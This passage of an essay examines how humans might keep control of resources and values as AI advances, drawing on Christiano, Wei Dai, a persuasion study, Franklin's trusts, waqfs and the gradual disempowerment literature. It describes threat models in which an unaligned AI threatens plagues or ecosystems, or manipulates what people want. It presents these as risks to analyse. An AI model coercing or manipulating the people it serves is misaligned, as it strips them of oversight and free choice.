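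Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders instead proposed a flexible limit on how much smarter than humans an AI could become.

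Amodei also wants a law to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days. Häggström (2026) called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He considered a case in which AI goes through six more generations once it starts improving itself. Waiting 14 days each time would add 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

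The gap between the two waiting periods is what we would expect from a company that fears losing ground to its competitors. Amodei described Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and argued that voluntary action isn't enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic draws other companies into the race. He added that it could set an example of responsible behaviour while in second place.

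Governments have gone no further. On 3 December, US officials met six companies that had signed an accord with the White House on controlling their own models. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. These measures may make AI safer, but they don't require anyone to slow down.

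The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on "super intelligence" by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Their presidents later met and agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this promise, and that President Trump opposed any global regulation of the technology.

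By December, the companies and governments involved had agreed that there was a danger and made some promises that they could easily withdraw. They are few and can talk to each other whenever they like, so humanity as a whole would probably find it harder to act together. But they still disagree about how serious the danger is, and a rival that everyone could see might unite them more effectively.

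Companies that slow down alone may also lose less ground than they fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. The article concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China. That reasoning works for a competitor that learns from the leader, but an unaligned AI that could find its own strategies would gain from every month that humans waited.

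## Staying alive and deciding freely

A group that postpones its decisions has to protect the people who will make them. If an AI's instructions are to serve whatever its owner eventually wants, the owner must live long enough to decide, and nobody must manipulate her in the meantime. An AI with a fixed goal has neither problem. An AI built to make paperclips would keep that goal even if all its engineers died or someone manipulated its owner.

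Christiano traces this weakness to how an aligned AI represents its goal. "Do what this person wants" is a short and complete instruction as long as the person is there to ask. Without her, the AI would need a full description of her values, which nobody has. The instruction keeps her influence flexible, but it also lets a rival attack that influence by harming her or changing what she wants.

### Attacks on bodies and ecosystems

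In Christiano's examples of the first kind of attack, an AI threatens to release an engineered plague or damages the ecosystems people rely on. Humans can't threaten the AI in the same way because it doesn't need food or air.

An attack like this could end human influence without damaging human property. Suppose humans own 99% of the world's resources, mostly power stations, computers and factories run by AI systems. A plague that killed everyone would leave all of these working. The AI systems might go on gathering resources for decades, but nobody would be left to decide what the resources were for.

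Christiano points out that values implemented in machines depend on a lot of complex infrastructure, which may be a greater or smaller liability than people's dependence on ecosystems. But a human group that competes through AI has both liabilities. If the electricity grid failed, the group's machines would stop along with its rival's, so the group would gain only if it could manage without machines for longer than its rival could.

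The simplest defence is physical isolation. A group could keep some of its members in sealed shelters while everyone else lived normally. If a thousand of them survived a plague, someone could still direct the machines, but the survivors might want very different things from the billions who died. Sheltering everyone would avoid this problem, though few people would choose to live that way for long.

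A more extreme option is to put people in cold storage and revive them once the danger has passed. Christiano thinks this is workable as a last resort, although most people would be very unhappy with a world that made it necessary. He thinks it almost certainly won't be needed. Nobody can yet revive a frozen person. Even if that became possible, people in storage couldn't deliberate, notice that their AI systems had gone wrong or press an off switch. They would depend completely on whoever was responsible for waking them.

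Eventually, an AI might work out what people would want without asking anyone alive. An attacker would then have nobody to kill or manipulate, but any mistake in the AI's model of people would lead it to pursue the wrong goals for the future, with nobody left to correct it. Christiano doesn't expect to rely on such a system until everyone is ready for it, many years after it first becomes possible.

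### Changing what people want

If an AI serves "whatever Paul wants", an attacker can redirect it by changing what Paul wants, without killing him. The AI will then faithfully carry out his new wishes, and an off switch won't help if he no longer wants to press it. An AI that served the preferences Paul would have on reflection could ignore a wish he would later disown, but it would have to judge which of his changes of mind came from manipulation and which from learning.

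Paul could defend himself against manipulation by talking to people only in tightly controlled settings. Christiano thinks this could be a bigger sacrifice than physical isolation. People might be fairly happy to keep their distance from anything that could infect them, but they would find it much harder to cut themselves off from other people. Contact with others also helps them stay sane, settle disagreements and hear arguments they would have missed. Someone who avoided all conversation would be safe from manipulation but would probably deliberate badly.

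Controlled contact is a compromise. For example, an assistant could read Paul's messages first, check their factual claims and leave out anything designed to frighten or flatter him. In one discussion of AI persuasion, a participant expected that by the time AI could produce dangerous hostile content, most people would never encounter any hostile content. Another asked how people would avoid it without retreating into an information bubble of trusted people and AI systems. A filter this thorough would also have more influence over Paul than anyone whose messages it blocked, so he would need very good reasons to trust it.

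### Values that are easy to argue for

Persuasion can also shift influence when nobody attacks anyone in particular, because some values may be easier to argue for than others. Christiano suggests that a simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" might win converts more easily than a subtle mixture of concerns about fairness, happiness and freedom. Supporters of the subtle view could hold as many meetings and buy as many advertisements and still win fewer people over.

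How much they lose depends on whether people can change their minds back. Suppose 3% of those who hold the subtle view switch to the simple one each year, and 2% of those who hold the simple view switch back. The simple view will eventually settle at 60% of the population. But if nobody who adopts the simple view ever leaves it, the subtle view will lose half its supporters about every 23 years, until hardly any are left. A small persuasive advantage is therefore much more dangerous when converts make their choice permanent, for instance by telling their AI systems to ignore any later change of mind.

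Christiano thinks this problem is ultimately more important than the vulnerability of individual people, because it can arise before anyone builds powerful AI. But he has mixed feelings about it, as he does about values changing between generations. His own views came partly from arguments, and he endorses some of the ways arguments change people.

His sympathy has limits. If a computer searched all possible arguments for one that made a person want to maximise complexity, he wouldn't conclude that the new goal was probably fine. Such a search selects arguments for their effect on the listener, and it would work equally well if the conclusion were false.

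### How well AI persuades people

These dangers depend partly on how persuasive AI can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that tried to increase their agreement, and then rated it again. The persuasive chats typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, and a comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

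The human persuaders were skilled and had strong reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy statements themselves, were each paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group came from the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

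| Persuader | Extra shift towards the statement, compared with the non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 12.9 points |

Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

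The coaching was a small test of whether people can copy an AI's strategy. Forty-three of the debaters came back to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but they became only 1 point more persuasive, which could have been chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were in that experiment.

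The debaters understood the AI's strategy but couldn't carry it out fast enough. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This supports Christiano's view that people would have to compete through AI systems of their own.

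The result also suggests a defence that would require people to give up less than isolation would. They could accept only short, slow messages from any AI they didn't trust, which would make it only as persuasive as a very good human debater. But they would still lose something they value, since participants who talked to the slower AI rated how much they had learned nearly 12 points lower. Labelling messages as AI-generated seems to be a weaker defence, because earlier research hadn't found that labels made the messages less persuasive.

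Listeners' judgement didn't offer much protection either. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend more on the people who build and deploy it than on its audience.

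Developers could therefore gain a kind of influence that their customers can't copy. If both sides of a political campaign used the same AI, neither would have an advantage, but the company that supplied it could decide which positions the AI would argue for well.

### From opinions to considered values

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

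Most of the effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

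A group that wants to decide freely could make its members wait several months between hearing an argument and acting on it, by which time most of the effect of a single conversation would have worn off. The delay would not help someone who made an irreversible decision on the day of the conversation. It might also fail against an AI that talked to people every week, if the effects of repeated conversations add up, which nobody has yet tested.

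The experiments show that AI can influence people's stated opinions and small donations. They don't show that it can change what people would want after years of thought, and an opinion about British policy is very different from a considered view about the purpose of the future. A change of opinion also isn't necessarily harmful. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so some participants may have moved closer to what they would think if they were well informed. Other models were far less accurate. To judge whether a participant's opinion had changed for the better, researchers would need to know what that person would have concluded after hearing the best case on every side and having time to consider it.

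The experiments are also a poor guide to whether some values are easier to argue for than others. The debaters picked the statements they expected to argue most persuasively, so nobody had to defend a view that was hard to explain. The participants volunteered for online surveys and were talking to strangers in writing. A friend or a doctor might resist an AI's influence much better than a stranger, and humans might also do better in speech.

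Opinions could narrow even if no AI tried to persuade anyone. Language models learn from what people write, and the models then influence what their users write. Suppose 60% of people hold one view and 40% hold another, and a model always gives the majority's answer. If a tenth of people adopt its answer each year, the minority will shrink to 14% after ten years. If the model instead gave each answer in proportion to its support, the shares would stay roughly the same. Losing the minority view is a serious problem for an undecided group, because the group might have chosen that view after more thought. The experiments don't show how strong this feedback is, because their AI systems were instructed to persuade.

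### Letting AI compete while people think

Christiano's broadest remedy is to *decouple* deliberation (which includes thinking, learning about the world and resolving disagreements) from competition (which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars). He worries that competition rewards people for adopting whatever values help them win, so the values that survive may not be ones they would have chosen.

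Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the future. They could pause their competition until they had worked out what they wanted, but they would have to stop a great deal of economic development as well as fighting, because a new factory or a better computer chip could give one of them an advantage later. Under decoupling, their AI systems keep earning money and defending them while Alice and Bob think. Once Alice and Bob have decided, they tell the systems how to use the influence the systems have gathered. They would lose little by leaving the competition to AI, because their own work would eventually add almost nothing to it.

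This requires aligned AI, and even then one commenter doubted that people could stay out of the competition. As rivals invented stranger tactics, the AI systems would face choices their owners had never considered. For example, an AI might need to ask Alice whether deleting a copy of a person counts as killing. She would then have to deliberate during the competition, which is what decoupling was supposed to prevent.

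The balance of power can also change while people are thinking. At first, neither Alice nor Bob knows who will end up stronger, so both have a reason to promise to treat the loser well. If they take ten years to agree on the details, one of them may have won by then and no longer need the agreement. Christiano suggests they quickly agree not to find out who is winning until they have reached a fuller settlement. Or they could promise that the winner will later divide the resources by carefully predicting what they would have agreed to while neither knew the outcome. He admits these ideas are "pretty weird", and he worries less about this problem than about persuasion.

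### When people can't trust each other's arguments

Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but every conversation also gives them a chance to manipulate each other. Either might rush to become smarter first, perhaps by handing more decisions to an AI that they don't fully trust. Their AI systems can protect their deliberation from competition over money and territory much more easily than they can remove competition within the deliberation itself.

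One commenter feared that persuasion would become so powerful that nobody could tell whether an outsider was deliberating in good faith. Small communities whose members trusted one another could still make progress, but they couldn't share what they learned with other communities. If one community discovered a serious mistake in everybody's plans, the others would have good reason to treat its warning as an attack.

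Christiano agreed that the line between deliberation and competition isn't clear for groups. He suggested that two people could separate and deliberate alone, perhaps for a very long time. They might then struggle to reunite, because either could have turned hostile while they were apart. They could try to restore trust by sharing detailed records of their histories. Another option is to agree early on to avoid some kinds of manipulation, before anyone has much reason to suspect the others. Wei Dai thought a sane civilisation would already have many people studying how to define manipulation and enforce agreements against it, but he knew of almost nobody doing so.

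Christiano doesn't claim that this solves the problem. He expects the result to be messy and doubts that people can ever completely separate competition from deliberation. This incomplete separation is a significant gap in the plan, because people who can't learn safely from one another are likely to make worse decisions about how to use the influence their AI systems have saved for them.

### Going wrong without competitors

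Competition also limits some kinds of bad thinking. A company that believes its own false forecasts loses money, and a rival with better forecasts takes its customers. If AI systems guarantee every group its share, a group with terrible habits of reasoning could keep a large part of the universe and waste it. Christiano describes three ways this could happen: a person might never think about what to do with her resources, a community might reason so badly that it reaches insane conclusions, and someone careless might eventually build an unaligned AI or drive himself insane.

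Wei Dai raises a more serious version of the worry, that human deliberation may have come as far as it has only because of competition. He argued that modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies conquered others, feared being conquered or wanted to match their rivals' living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift at random, as fashions do, because people often adopt beliefs partly to signal loyalty or intelligence. New technology such as social media can also disrupt good habits without anyone intending it.

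He also noted that people argue and write partly to win status, jobs, allies and mates. Nobody knows whether they would reason more honestly or lose interest if their AI systems did all the competing.

Christiano saw little evidence that groups go wrong permanently on the scale Wei Dai feared. He thought he and Wei Dai disagreed mainly about how many people would fail without competition. He guessed that bad deliberation would lose about 20% of the future's potential value, half of it through mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. He thought competition might prevent half of these avoidable mistakes but would do little about the rest. Wei Dai estimated the total loss at well over 50%.

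Christiano estimates that competition saves about 5% of the future's value by correcting people's mistakes, so by his estimate decoupling is worthwhile if it prevents a greater loss. Wei Dai's figures imply that competition could be worth far more and that removing it could be a disaster. Neither estimate is based on measurements. Wei Dai cited recent examples of people he had thought sensible adopting baseless beliefs, and Christiano cited the rarity of permanent decline in history. But no past society has guaranteed all its members wealth and safety whatever they believed, so history can't settle a dispute about such a society.

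Christiano would keep some competitive pressure. Countries could still compete to be good places to live, for example, while agreeing not to fight wars. A careful group could also ask which of its choices would make it lose in open competition, and whether it still endorses them. This exercise would help groups that are already fairly careful, but the communities Wei Dai worries about are the least likely to do it.

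### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a *long reflection*, a period after humanity has made itself safe from catastrophe, in which people work out what to do with the future before taking steps they can't undo. If it succeeded, people who were still undecided would have the time they need to think, without having to grow as fast as possible meanwhile.

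The delay itself would lose very little of the future's value. Christiano estimates that each year of waiting loses about a billionth of it. At that rate, reflecting for 10,000 years would lose one part in 100,000, much less than people would gain from almost any improvement in what they chose to do afterwards.

The economist Robin Hanson objects that enforcing a long reflection would require a dangerous concentration of control. A single group that left early to settle distant galaxies could make the others' deliberation pointless, so some authority would have to watch everyone able to leave. A ban on locust-like agents could be fairly narrow, but this authority would have to restrain people with ordinary ambitions too. It might also end up deciding which changes to human nature and which new ideas were too risky to allow during the reflection, and it would have a strong interest in what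 people concluded.

The danger grows with the length of the reflection. Suppose people who decided today would achieve 50% of the future's potential value, while those who reflected first would achieve 80%. Suppose also that each year there is a 0.1% chance that the authority seizes the future for itself and everything of value is lost. If reflection took 200 years, it would achieve about 65% on average, which is better than deciding today. If it took 1,000 years, it would achieve only 29%, which is worse. So although there is plenty of time for reflection on astronomical timescales, the risk of a seizure may limit it to a few centuries.

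Decoupling might reduce the need for an authority, since people could think while their AI systems went on competing. But a commenter pointed out that efficient competitors would still settle space as fast as possible, and some ships would go so far that their passengers could never communicate with the people they had left. Christiano replied that he expected strong global coordination before anyone settled space. His best single guess was that people would make agreements so that slower thinkers didn't fall far behind, but he thought it much more likely that something else would happen. He had imagined deliberation taking ten years or perhaps a generation, but wasn't sure that even this was realistic. His plan therefore needs less control than a long pause would, but someone would still have to be able to stop the first settlers from leaving.

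He expects something like a reflection to happen anyway. Technology could transform the world within decades, but he thinks many people will choose to keep living recognisable lives, raising children and changing their norms gradually, because people know and trust that kind of moral change most. In his view, this slower community would be the main line of human history and would eventually decide what the rest of the universe should be used for.

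To protect such a community, Christiano is most inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. He thinks much of the avoidable loss from bad deliberation would come from people locking in mistaken views that they could otherwise correct by changing their minds. A rule against telling an AI to ignore all one's future opinions would leave people free to think, trade and travel, so it would need far less policing than a worldwide pause. But someone would still have to decide which commitments to forbid. A promise never to seize other people's property is also binding, and people who want time to think may need such promises most.

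## Keeping control of resources over generations

A rule that protects people's shares while they think has to outlast the people who made it. The longer a group waits to decide, the more often its resources pass to new owners, trustees and governments, and the group can lose control at every handover. Many people have tried to hold wealth for later generations, so there is some history to learn from.

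### Franklin's two trusts

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. *Ben Franklin’s Gift That Keeps On Giving* (Schwartz, 2009) values each gift at roughly $100,000 in 2008 dollars. Franklin wrote in his will, reproduced in *Ben's Life and Will*, that he wished to be "useful even after my Death, if possible". The cities had to lend the money at 5% interest to married men under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship and wanted to start a business. After a hundred years, each city would spend about three-quarters of its fund on public works and lend out the rest for another century, after which the restrictions would end.

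Franklin expected each fund to hold £131,000 after the first century, according to *Ben Franklin Trusts* (2017). That is what £1,000 becomes in a hundred years at 5%, and it was worth about $580,000 at the exchange rate of his day. *The Last Page* reports that Boston, which gave up the loans and invested in the stock market, had $391,000. Philadelphia had $172,350 in 1907. Boston's fund had grown at about 4.6% a year, less than half a percentage point below the expected rate, but it ended up a third smaller than Franklin expected.

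Philadelphia kept lending, and from 1940 most of the loans were mortgages, according to the blog post *People in the 1990s had their mortgages financed thanks to Benjamin Franklin!* (2013). Woltman (1990), in *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*, reported that Boston's fund held about $4.5 million by the 200th anniversary. Philadelphia's fund held about $2 million, of which the city received $520,000 and the state received most of the rest.

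The money therefore survived for 200 years, and people who knew far more than Franklin about their cities' needs decided how to use it. But those people answered to voters and legislators, not to anyone Franklin had chosen. Philadelphia first planned to use its share to promote tourism. After some public outcry, a panel recommended helping young people study trades and applied science, which was closer to what Franklin had wanted. His wishes still mattered in 1990 only because living people chose to respect them.

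### Endowments that could not adapt

A *waqf* is an endowment under Islamic law, in which an owner permanently dedicates property to a stated purpose, such as running a school or a fountain. Kuran (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, argues that waqfs gave property owners economic security in return for providing social services. Waqfs were long a major source of these services in the Middle East. In principle, the manager had to follow the founder's instructions exactly.

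That rule made the money harder to divert, but it also stopped honest managers from responding to new needs. In practice, managers often got around the founders' instructions. Kuran says this eroded the system's legitimacy and was no substitute for the lawful ways a corporation can change course. His *Islamic Economic Institutions* (2018) concludes that the waqf locked capital into inefficient uses.

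The rigidity also kept waqfs from joining lasting political coalitions, as Kuran (2013) explains in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East*. A waqf's founder had essentially set its activities and designed it to provide a service on its own. A group that protects its resources this way may therefore be unable to make the agreements it needs to defend them.

Suppose a rigid fund has a 0.2% chance each year of losing its assets, and a 1% chance each year that its purpose becomes pointless. After 200 years, it has a 67% chance of still having its assets, but only a 9% chance of having both its assets and a purpose worth serving. A fund whose trustees can change its purpose might be easier to rob or corrupt, with a 0.8% chance of loss each year, but it would have a 20% chance of being useful after 200 years. With these numbers, flexibility is worth the extra danger. If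 the chance of the purpose becoming pointless were only 0.1% a year, the rigid fund would do better.

Founders can partly avoid this choice by fixing who will decide and when, while leaving the purpose open. Franklin did this for the end of his fund's second century. The use of the fund then depends on the people who decide, and a founder who dies before they do so cannot correct them.

### The case for patient philanthropy

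In the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), the economist Philip Trammell argues that donors who care about the distant future should usually invest their money and give it away much later, perhaps after centuries. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $17 million in 200 years. Later trustees will also know more. A donor two centuries ago couldn't have known that mosquito nets prevent malaria, because almost nobody knew about germs. And there is no particular reason to expect that money can do the most good now.

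Land leases show how cheaply a patient buyer can acquire influence over the far future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land, so someone who buys the land and sells such a lease pays a net cost of only about 10% of the land's price to control it after the lease ends. If the same ratio held for the second century, the right to the land from the 200th year onwards would cost about 1% of its price.

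Trammell expects that patient owners could eventually hold nearly all the world's assets, for the same reason that patient investors accumulate more wealth than others in markets. They could then no longer buy influence over the future cheaply from impatient people. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) concludes that, under the usual economic assumptions, patient donors should nearly always keep most of their money invested.

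The argument suits people who don't yet know what they want, because they can gather resources while they learn. But recipients can invest too. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who put it in an index fund and earn 7% a year. After a century, they and their heirs would own $8.68 trillion. The money grows as fast as it would in a foundation, but the recipients decide how to use it. A foundation that keeps the money preserves the donor's influence, which isn't the same as preserving influence for people in general.

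Critics also object to how much money foundations already hold back. When Galle (2016) published *Pay It Forward?*, American foundations and similar bodies had about $1 trillion in investments and spent only a tiny fraction of it each year. Donors could typically take a tax deduction for their gifts at once, however long the foundation waited to spend them. Other taxpayers therefore help pay for the delay, which gives them a reason to change the rules. A large fund may also attract people who want to seize it. Trammell accepts that this risk might grow with the fund's size, but thinks a larger fund could also spend more to protect itself.

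### How small risks add up

If a group has the same chance r of losing control each year, its chance of still having control after t years is

(1 − r)ᵗ.

In *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, Dickens (2020) collected estimates of r. Two of 23 major countries, Russia and China, expropriated assets nationwide between 1900 and 2018, both after communist revolutions. Weighted by market size, the rate is about 0.05% a year. After what he called a cursory look, Trammell put the combined risk of expropriation and value drift at 0.5% a year for institutions that were explicitly trying to last a long time and had fairly well-defined values. Surveys and other evidence about effective altruism donors suggest that about 10% of individuals abandon their charitable values each year.

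The table adds 2%, a rough guess for a committed donor who sets up a well-designed fund.

| Yearly risk | What it describes | In control after 30 years | After 200 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Nationwide expropriation | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5% | Institutions built to last | 86% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 2% | A committed donor's fund | 55% | 1.8% | Almost nil |
| 10% | Individual donors | 4% | – | – |

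If a group has a 0.5% chance of losing its resources each year, it will probably keep them through the generation of deliberation that Christiano imagined, but probably not through several centuries. At 2% a year, its chance of keeping them for even thirty years is only slightly above half. Nobody has measured either rate well.

High returns don't remove the problem. Suppose a fund earns 5% a year while the world economy grows at 3%. If nothing goes wrong, its share of the world's wealth grows 47-fold in 200 years. With a 2% yearly chance of losing everything, its average share after 200 years is about 82% of what it started with. That average combines about a 2% chance of holding 47 times its original share with a 98% chance of having nothing. This risk matters little to a donor who cares only about averages, but it should matter a great deal to a group that relies on the fund to keep any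 influence at all.

Splitting the money between trusts in different countries would make the group much less likely to lose everything, although the average amount that survives would be the same. If each of ten trusts has an independent 0.5% risk of failing every year, there is a 99% chance that at least one survives for 200 years, compared with 37% for a single trust. Dickens makes the same point about value drift, since the others lose little if one of many donors has a change of heart. The benefit disappears if one event can ruin all the trusts together, as a world government or an unaligned AI might.

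Saving for a shorter time would reduce the risk even more. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss holding money until AI is rapidly speeding up research and growth. They think investments could plausibly return 10 to 100 times their value in that period. A fund with a 2% yearly risk of failure has an 82% chance of lasting ten years. Donors could protect the fund from their own changes of mind by irrevocably handing it to an independent foundation with a binding constitution, but like a waqf's founder, they would then be unable to correct it. MacAskill and Davidson describe their work as early-stage research.

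### What the survivors don't show

Franklin's trusts are famous partly because they lasted. Suppose half of all trusts have a 0.5% risk of failing each year and the other half have a 2% risk. About 81% of them will fail within 200 years, but 95% of the survivors will be from the safer half. A historian who studied only the survivors would greatly underestimate the risk that the average founder faced.

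The same bias affects estimates of investment returns. Wiblin pointed out that these often come from stock markets that still exist and leave out those that went to zero, such as Russia's. Trammell agreed, and in his paper he used a lower return than the 7% that American shares have averaged. Even a fund that keeps its assets and invests in a successful country can do badly. The trustees of the American Wellington R. Burt's estate are said to have lost about three-quarters of its real value over almost a century, although they paid out little and nobody seized the money.

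Counting failures can mislead in the other direction, by making each waqf seem more fragile than it was. Thousands of waqfs disappeared, but if a conquest destroys every waqf in a region, a thousand closures are evidence of one disaster. With a 0.5% chance of such a conquest each year, a region would have less than a 1% chance of keeping any of its waqfs for a thousand years, however many it had.

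An institution can also survive without keeping its original values. One commenter on Dickens's essay observed that the Catholic Church now promotes quite different things than it did in the eleventh century. Institutions may last for centuries because they change their values, so a historian who counts them as successes will underestimate value drift. The same commenter doubted that organisations with stable values would come to dominate, because staying true to their values puts them at a disadvantage against competitors that are free to change.

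The yearly risk may also fall over time. *Discounting and Consumption Over an Uncertain Horizon* used British birth statistics to estimate how likely families are to die out in each generation. The results fit a pattern in which families that have already lasted a long time are less likely to die out soon. If trusts follow the same pattern, the table would overstate the risk to old trusts, though a new founder's trust would still face a higher risk in its early years.

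### Heirs who want something else

Christiano illustrates value drift between generations with a sixteenth-century noble who gathers power and passes it on to his descendants. Even if they keep all of it, they may use it for things he would have hated. If each generation kept 90% of its parents' values, his descendants would share only 19% of his after sixteen generations.

Christiano doesn't worry much about this, because he isn't sure it is a loss and he expects people to keep trusting gradual moral change. Most people today would agree that it was better for the noble's descendants to stop believing in hereditary rank. The noble himself might have agreed after enough thought. In that case, his descendants' views were closer to his preferences-on-reflection than his own views were.

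But people today are poor judges of whether past drift was good, since the drift produced the values they judge it by. Every generation can look back and see its ancestors approaching its own views, whichever way those views moved. The noble would have been just as confident that the changes separating him from his medieval ancestors were good.

Values may also drift for different reasons in the future. In the past, people changed their values while living and working with others whose cooperation they needed. If AI systems do most of the work and much of the talking, children's values may depend more on what those systems are good at promoting. Someone who approves of moral change through experience and argument has no reason to approve of change that happens this way. Christiano's reasons for being calm about drift are therefore stronger for the communities he imagines, which keep raising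 children in recognisable ways, than for societies that don't.

Preventing all drift in values would be worse. A noble who had permanently bound his descendants would have locked in his mistakes along with whatever he got right. A group that wants to stay flexible needs a way for its heirs to learn without anyone else choosing their values for them, but nobody has found a reliable way to tell whether heirs' values changed through learning or were chosen by someone else.

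Christiano also worries about influence passing to institutions that pursue their own measures of success. A foundation might judge its managers by the size of its endowment, because that is easy to count. The managers would then have a reason never to spend anything, even after the people the foundation was meant to serve had decided what they wanted. This could happen even if everyone involved were honest and shared the founder's values. AI would make this worse if, like the assistant in Hubinger's example, it were much better at goals that are easy to measure than at other goals.

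### Losing influence while every AI obeys

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose its influence without any AI seizing power. They consider the economy, culture and the state, which serve people fairly well partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without human work.

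For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay workers, and consumer spending is around 70% of output. People can buy what they want mainly because their work is worth something. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and companies have less reason to make things for them. Strikes no longer put pressure on employers, and neither do boycotts by people with little money to withhold.

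People can lose control of resources even if every AI does what its owner asks and every owner has a sensible reason for asking. For example, a company's owner lets an AI choose suppliers because it chooses better and faster than the staff. Her competitors do the same, and any that insist on close human oversight lose customers. Young people expect this and stop training for the work, so fewer people can do it or check it.

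States could also come to depend less on their citizens. If half of all workers went on strike, a government that relied on income tax would lose about half of its revenue, while one that taxed the profits of AI companies might lose almost nothing. The second government would have much less reason to give its citizens a say. It could also use AI to influence what they believe, making it harder for them to organise. People may also turn to AI for art and even companionship, so they would have less influence on one another.

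A loss in one system makes it harder to use the others as a defence. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but the companies that gain from automation could spend their profits on changing the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions isn't enough.

They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable or grow richer but direct an ever smaller part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Only the second would look like a disaster to the people living through it, but both would end their flexible influence.

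### Whether owners keep their share

The most direct reply to the worry that AI will take humans' income is that people own the machines. Carlsmith takes this idea seriously, though he finds it strange to picture AI assistants earning money for their owners. If humans own all the capital and every AI obeys its owner, all income still belongs to humans after wages have fallen to nothing. On this view, the end of human labour only changes which humans receive that income.

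Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live on income from capital, government payments or a universal basic income. They argue that people could still lose control over what the economy does. Suppose an AI-run company reinvests everything it earns in more computers, which it uses to earn more. Its shareholders grow richer on paper. They still have influence if they can make the company stop and build hospitals instead. If they can't understand its accounts, or can only sell their shares to someone else who leaves everything to the AI, their ownership gives them much less influence.

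Ownership can also move away from people without theft. Suppose each generation leaves 5% of its wealth to foundations that AI systems run under fixed instructions. After ten generations, living people would control only about 60% of the wealth, even if the foundations earned no higher returns than other investors. An AI that followed a dead founder's instructions perfectly would give founders the obedience that waqf founders wanted from their managers, but it would also remove the small flexibility that disobedient managers used to provide.

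Owners also depend on states to enforce their claims. The low historical rate of expropriation comes from a period when governments needed productive people and usually did better by letting them keep their property. A government that needed only the machines could take them from owners who had no other way to resist. But a state run by obedient AI might enforce property law more reliably than any state in history. The 0.05% figure doesn't show which is more likely, because neither kind of state has existed.

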